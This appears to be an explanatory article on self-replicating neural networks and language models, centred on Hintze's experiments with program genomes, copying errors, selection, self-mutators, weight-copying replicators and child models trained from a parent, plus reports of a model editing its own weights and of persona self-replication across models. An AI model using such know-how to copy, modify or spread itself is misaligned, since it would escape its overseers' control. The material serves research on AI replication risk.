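| Network | Digits recognised | Errors per copy | Viable offspring | Fitness (product of the two shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 93% | under 0.02 | 99.9% | 0.93 |
| Parent, with the mutation | 96% | 5.5 | 6.3% | 0.06 |
| Offspring | 94% | under 0.02 | 99.6% | 0.94 |

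The parent's lineage would normally have died out. But at 5.5 errors per copy, one of its offspring received six mutations at once. These moved the layer back to copying and raised the loss weight slightly, making the offspring a little fitter than its grandparent. Three of the six mutations had spread through the whole population by generation 1,439. Clune and colleagues' Avida populations rarely made such a jump once their error rates had evolved to be lower.

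The errors were also most frequent at the two ends of the genome. Networks that received random images instead of digits made 2.3 times as many errors, so an unfamiliar environment could raise the error rate, as some chemicals do in living cells.

The mutants were viable largely because Shvartzman and Ram had trained the translator on a million example programs with random noise in the bits, so that a wrong bit would often leave the program working. Lethal mutations also became rarer during the run, which they interpret as survival of the flattest.

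An earlier design copied the weights themselves. In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) trained a network with 20,100 weights to output the value of any weight given its position. Their best network's copies were off by an average of 0.0065 per weight. A network whose weights are all zero would copy itself perfectly, but it couldn't do anything else. A network trained both to copy itself and to recognise digits got 90.4% of the digits right, compared with 96.3% for an identical network without the copying task. Its copying got worse as training continued. Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025) write in *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* that imperfect copying made such networks lose their other abilities after some generations.

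### A language model whose genome is a program

Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, trained a network to reproduce the code that trains it. Hintze gave small language models a similar life cycle:

1. An outside program, called the box, runs the genome, which is a Python program of 1,791 bytes. The genome writes a training program.
2. The training program builds a language model with random weights and trains it on the text of the genome until the model can recite it.
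3. The box gives the model the prompt "Let there be life!" and records the reply byte by byte. The reply is the offspring's genome.

The genome has the same two uses as von Neumann's tape. The box runs it to build the offspring, and the model copies it as text. The box never inspects or alters a genome. It also blocks access to the network and to other replicators' files, so that no offspring can copy its parent's weights.

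Copying errors arise in the third step. For each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible byte, and the box draws a byte at random according to those probabilities. Even a well-trained model assigns a small probability to the wrong bytes, so the box sometimes draws one.

Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, which corresponds to about 0.33 errors per copy if errors are independent, but they may not be. In one mutant, the file name `offspring.model` became `ox.tering.model`, with four wrong bytes in a row. A model continues from the text it has already produced, so one wrong byte probably makes another error more likely.

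That mutant died because the box could not find its model under the new name. The other 16 mutants died too. If 37% of the mutations had been neutral, as in Schulte and colleagues' tests of ordinary software, the chance of all 17 dying would have been about 1 in 2,400. So the neutral fraction for this genome is probably much lower. These errors change single characters rather than whole statements, and very few such changes leave a Python program working.

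Without living mutants, Hintze couldn't test whether mutations are heritable, and therefore added 1,027 bytes of comments, text that Python ignores. This produced a viable mutant with "evs." in place of the word "ever". All 20 of its offspring carried the change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

An AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the genome and the experiment code and ran the experiments, while Hintze reviewed the work. To see whether other language models could write a self-replicator, Hintze described the box to them and asked for a genome. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven openly available models with 14 to 32 billion weights. None of the 18 compressed models that Hintze ran locally succeeded. The smallest successful model was Qwen3.6 27B. Opus 5.5 failed this test because its provider's content filter blocked the request.

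Two of the successful genomes nearly eliminate copying errors. GPT-6.1 Sol's code multiplies the model's scores by 16 before the box draws a byte, which raises the odds in favour of the correct byte to at least the 16th power. The code is meant to train until the correct byte is about 40 times as likely as all the others together. If training gets that far, the multiplication raises the odds to more than 10²⁵ to 1, and fewer than one copy in 10²¹ will contain an error. Gemini 4 Argon's code multiplies the scores by 20. A good programmer would be expected to choose a design like this, because the prompt defined success as an exact copy, but it leaves almost no variation for selection to act on.

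### Selection for better copying

Hintze had to build a less accurate copier to observe selection. The model has only about 27,000 weights and learns slowly, so about 5.5% of its offspring are exact copies. The formula for exact copies gives about 2.9 errors per copy at that rate.

Hintze also included 48 comment lines, called genes, that mutations can change harmlessly. The program calculates its training settings from these genes. For example, `#~ r=r-10` lowers the learning rate tenfold. If an error damages a gene, the program skips that line and the setting shifts a little.

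Each replicator receives a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Training the ancestor's model takes 15.6 trillion and each offspring costs another trillion, so the ancestor can afford 24 offspring. On average it leaves

24 × 0.055 = 1.3

exact copies, just above the one it needs to replace itself. The box then draws 100 of the population's offspring at random for the next generation. At this fidelity, only five or six of them would be exact copies, so the population was in real danger of dying out by chance. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 replicators were viable.

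Two mutations saved the model. Each deleted the line break between two genes, which merged them into one unreadable line and switched both off. The first mutation widened the model slightly, and the second raised its learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00025.

| Replicator | Training cost (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation (generation 2) | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
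| With both mutations (generation 3) | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

By generation 16, all 88 viable replicators carried both mutations, and copy fidelity had risen from 5.5% to 92%. Copying errors had supplied the variation for this improvement, which was mostly a reduction in those errors. At 92% fidelity, copies average only about 0.08 errors each, so the population had far fewer new mutants than at the start.

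This is good evidence that a language model can meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. It is much weaker evidence of how easily such a model would improve, because Hintze deliberately set the learning rate too low and placed genes in the program that could raise it, so a single mutation could produce a large improvement. The result also comes from a single population, and a memory failure wiped out the offspring of 39 replicators in its first generation. Hintze plans to release the code once a journal accepts the manuscript. Until then, other groups can use the ancestral genomes printed in the appendix, but they can't rerun the whole experiment.

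In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how little they trained their models, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant with ruined genes hardly trained its model at all and took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, despite having a fitness of zero. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population was extinct in generation 18.

### What adapts and what drifts

Following populations for hundreds of generations takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also ran three single lineages. At each step, the box tested some offspring and continued with the best, even if it was worse than its parent.

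One lineage carried Ambrose Bierce's short story *Moxon's Master* in its comments, though no part of the program used it. Selection favoured copying that was accurate and needed little computation. The number of operations per copy fell from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion, partly because the model lost its attention layer, the component that relates each symbol to earlier ones. A model can recite a fixed text without that layer by using a table of which byte belongs in which position. The story lost its title and some of its words, and two deletions shortened it from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. Hintze counts all of these changes to the story as drift, the accumulation of changes that selection neither favours nor removes. Selection probably favoured the two deletions to some extent, though, because a shorter genome takes less computation to copy.

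Another lineage carried 100 facts as questions and answers, and its model trained to answer them as well as copy them. The box tested the model's knowledge but didn't use the results for selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines had mutated, and the model answered 84 questions correctly. Most of the copying errors were in the questions. One question had turned into "Sporo played at Wimbledon?", with the answer still "tennis".

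The last lineage had to play a simple game, and its genome included the controller for it. In the game, blocks fall towards an agent that can move left or right and has to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The agent's four sensors have a gap in the middle, so it needs to remember what it saw earlier to tell the sizes apart. The controller is a row of 64 letters, one for each combination of sensor readings and memory. Each letter, from A to L, specifies a move and what to remember next.

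A model that reproduces its genome accurately would hardly ever change the controller, so Hintze built a *self-mutator* into the training program. It trains the model on eight versions of the genome, in which each of the controller's 64 letters has a 1 in 16 chance of being replaced by a random one. The model learns to reproduce the rest of the genome exactly but to change about four of the controller's letters in each copy.

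With 20 offspring to choose from at each step, the controller's score rose quickly. It started at 0.475, about what a random controller gets. By step 8 it had passed 0.775, the best possible score without memory, and at step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor, it reached a perfect score. When Hintze held the memory fixed, the same controller scored only 0.5, so it relied on its memory.

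The self-mutator avoids the trade-off between fidelity and variation. On average, 16 of 20 offspring matched their parent exactly outside the controller, and nearly all offspring had at least one changed letter inside it. Roughly 78% of copies should therefore have been working mutants. If errors had been spread evenly across the 3,495-byte genome and only the controller's 64 letters could change without harm, the share of viable mutants could never have exceeded about 0.7%. The controller is like the extra part D in von Neumann's machine, whose description can change without affecting reproduction. Some disease-causing bacteria similarly have stretches of DNA that mutate much faster than the rest.

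The language model didn't make the search faster. Hintze ran the same procedure 30 times with an ordinary program mutating the 64 letters, and the scores rose at about the same rate.

Selection in this lineage depended only on the controller's score, so the rest of the genome could deteriorate as long as the genome could still replicate. At step 2, a mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy. At step 97, the self-mutator changed its own code and could no longer write three of the twelve letters. The controller still reached a perfect score ten steps later, but a lineage that still needed those letters might have stopped improving.

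### Weights as the genome

All of these replicators train a new model in every generation. Hintze also tested a version that skips training and passes on its weights directly. Its 10,761 weights produce a program of about 2,000 bytes, which loads those weights, changes a few at random and saves them as the offspring. An error in outputting the program can affect how a replicator builds its offspring, but the offspring inherit the weights rather than the faulty text, and they use those weights to output their own program.

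The program also contains a controller for the block game, this time with every letter repeated eight times and a majority vote to protect against errors. Selection was strong, with each additional success in 80 trials raising fitness by 20%. The ancestor succeeded in 40. Hintze started 100 populations of 100 replicators at each of four mutation rates and ran them for up to 5,000 generations:

| Chance of changing each weight | Changed weights per copy | Average success at the end | Highest population average | Viable replicators at the end |
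|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 57% | 65% | most populations extinct |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 59% | 73% | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 60% | 77% | 61% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 57% | 68% | 75% |

All four groups improved a little and then stalled. The best populations mostly reached their highest scores early. Meanwhile, broken replicators became more common. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, half of them by about generation 1,300. Hintze attributes this to mutational meltdown. The code that copies the weights fills 1,430 of the program's 2,030 bytes, so most changes to the text affect that code.

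Twelve populations at the highest rate escaped extinction by no longer mutating. The instruction that changes the weights begins with `w.add_(`. In nearly every viable replicator in these frozen populations, it had become `w.add#0`. Python treats everything after a `#` as a comment, and the remaining `w.add` does nothing, so the program still ran but made exact copies. These replicators had no broken offspring, so they took over, and adaptation ended.

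Hintze notes that this change evolved independently in all 12 populations. But they all started from the same ancestor, so the result shows only that the change was easy to reach from one set of weights. Populations descended from other ancestors might have frozen less often or in other ways.

Penalising exact copies didn't help. In 80 further populations, Hintze gave every offspring identical to its parent a fitness of zero. All 80 populations died out, either by meltdown or because too few offspring differed from their parents.

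### Does the way of mutating matter?

Hintze thinks lineages of models that copy their own weights are unlikely to evolve in this way, because they either break or stop mutating. The experiments support this for very small models with one type of mutation, random noise that is as likely to change the copying code as the controller. Hintze tested other mutation sizes, model widths and controller encodings only in single populations.

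A large model might tolerate mutations considerably better. Gan and Isola found that random changes to the weights of large models often leave their abilities nearly intact. An AI agent can also copy a file with one short command, whereas Hintze's replicator has to output more than a thousand bytes of code without a serious mistake. Mutations should therefore be less likely to damage the agent's ability to copy itself, though nobody has tested this over many generations.

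Designers can also limit the size of mutations. In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), each living cell in a grid runs a small neural network, and a cell sometimes takes a mutated copy of a neighbour's network. No weight can change by more than 1 in a single copy, which rules out the rare, very large changes that bell-curve noise allows.

Pedersen and colleagues let each network generate the random changes for its own offspring and inherit the settings that control the size of those changes. They also added a small amount of noise to every copy, regardless of the settings. A lineage could therefore greatly reduce its mutation rate but never reach zero, and later mutations could raise the rate again.

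They tested this by having networks balance a pole on a moving cart. At generation 600 they swapped the controls for left and right, and at generation 1,000 they swapped them back. In all ten runs, the population recovered a perfect score after both changes, usually within a few generations. None of the five other evolutionary methods they tried did so consistently. The networks became more varied soon after each swap and more alike later.

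Apart from the permanent noise, Pedersen and colleagues' system differs from Hintze's replicators in that an outer program copies the parent, adds the changes and selects the best networks. A mutation can produce a bad network, but it can't damage the copying routine. Freezing and meltdown are much bigger threats when the weights being mutated also do the copying.

A model could also change its own weights deliberately. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-weight model that received its own weights, a set of graded answers to practice maths problems, and a programming workspace with training tools switched off. In eight reported sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

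This is far from evolution, since every session restarted from the original weights and no model copied itself. The newspaper also found no independent replication of the result. But if the result holds up, exact copying and blind mutation would not be the only options for a replicator.

### Teaching a child model

A large language model's program text can't contain everything the model has learned, so an offspring that starts with random weights has to learn it from its parent. Hintze tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights. Its developers had trained it on about 36 trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words).

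The genome, now 14,258 bytes long, has the parent write a large amount of text on no particular topic and trains a new model of the same design to predict each next token with the same probabilities as the parent. The child also occasionally trains on the genome itself. Qwen3-0.6B was too small to write such a program, so Hintze first trained it to recite one.

After 2 billion tokens, the child copied the genome well. Of 16 offspring genomes, 13 worked and 11 were exact. It had learned much less of what its parent could do:

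| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts at easy Python functions that worked | 81% | 39% |
| Attempts at medium ones | 64% | 14% |
| Attempts at hard ones | 34% | 0% |

Hintze also gave the parent and child seven standard tests and measured how much of the parent's margin over random guessing the child kept. The average was 36%. On a four-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, that would mean a child scoring 39.4% if its parent scored 65%. The share kept ranged from 78% on science questions with a supporting passage to zero on a harder set of science questions.

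More training would help, but Hintze's data can't show how much. The average levels off at 41% in the best-fitting curve, though a straight line fits about equally well.

The losses were also uneven. The child retained half of the facts on which its parent's confidence was highest and only a quarter of the others. These errors all push in the same direction, as they do in repeatedly rewritten text, so they are a poor source of variation. If every generation kept 36% of its parent's margin, a grandchild would have 13% of the original and a great-grandchild 5%. Hintze expects further losses in each generation but didn't measure them.

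It is also unknown whether siblings would differ in ways that selection could act on. The children in this experiment were stages of a single training run, from 25 million to 2 billion tokens, so they differed mainly in how much training they had received.

Even replication over several generations remains unproven in this mode. Hintze counted an offspring genome as viable if it ran and wrote working copies of the two programs, a test that takes much less computation than training another model. Only one child's genome went on to train a grandchild, and that grandchild had no viable offspring. It had trained on only 100 million tokens, the amount set in its genome, and children of the original model that trained on so little text had no viable offspring either. Training on more text would probably fix this but would require more computation.

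The 2-billion-token child took about two days on a rented H200 graphics processor, which cost $100 to $200, or three days on a high-end consumer card. Hintze estimates that a population of 100 children with 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one such card. A company with thousands of processors could do it much faster, so the cost mainly rules out amateurs.

### Copying the weights and then training them

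It would take less computation to copy the weights exactly and then train the copy a little further on a set of inherited texts that can mutate. The child would keep nearly all of its parent's knowledge, and changes to the texts would supply the variation. Hintze discusses this method but didn't test it.

The forum post *persona self replication experiment* describes training GPT-4o to support a particular persona, a stable character that the model adopts in conversation, and then having that persona direct the training of an unmodified GPT-4o. The original had difficulty telling the resulting copy from itself, and the method also worked on Llama-3.3-70B, a model from another company. The replicator here is the persona, which can be copied to a model with entirely different weights. The post's main result concerns how faithful the copies are. To evolve, personas would also need heritable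 differences that affect how often they spread.

Hintze would call copying followed by training "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution, because the offspring inherit what their parent acquired during its lifetime. The distinction matters less for Lewontin's conditions. Inherited differences between sets of training texts could meet those conditions even though every copy of the weights was exact. Other researchers have had models write their own training data, and have merged and mutated the weights of populations of models. But as far as Hintze knows, nobody has built a lineage in which the texts themselves are inherited, mutated and selected.
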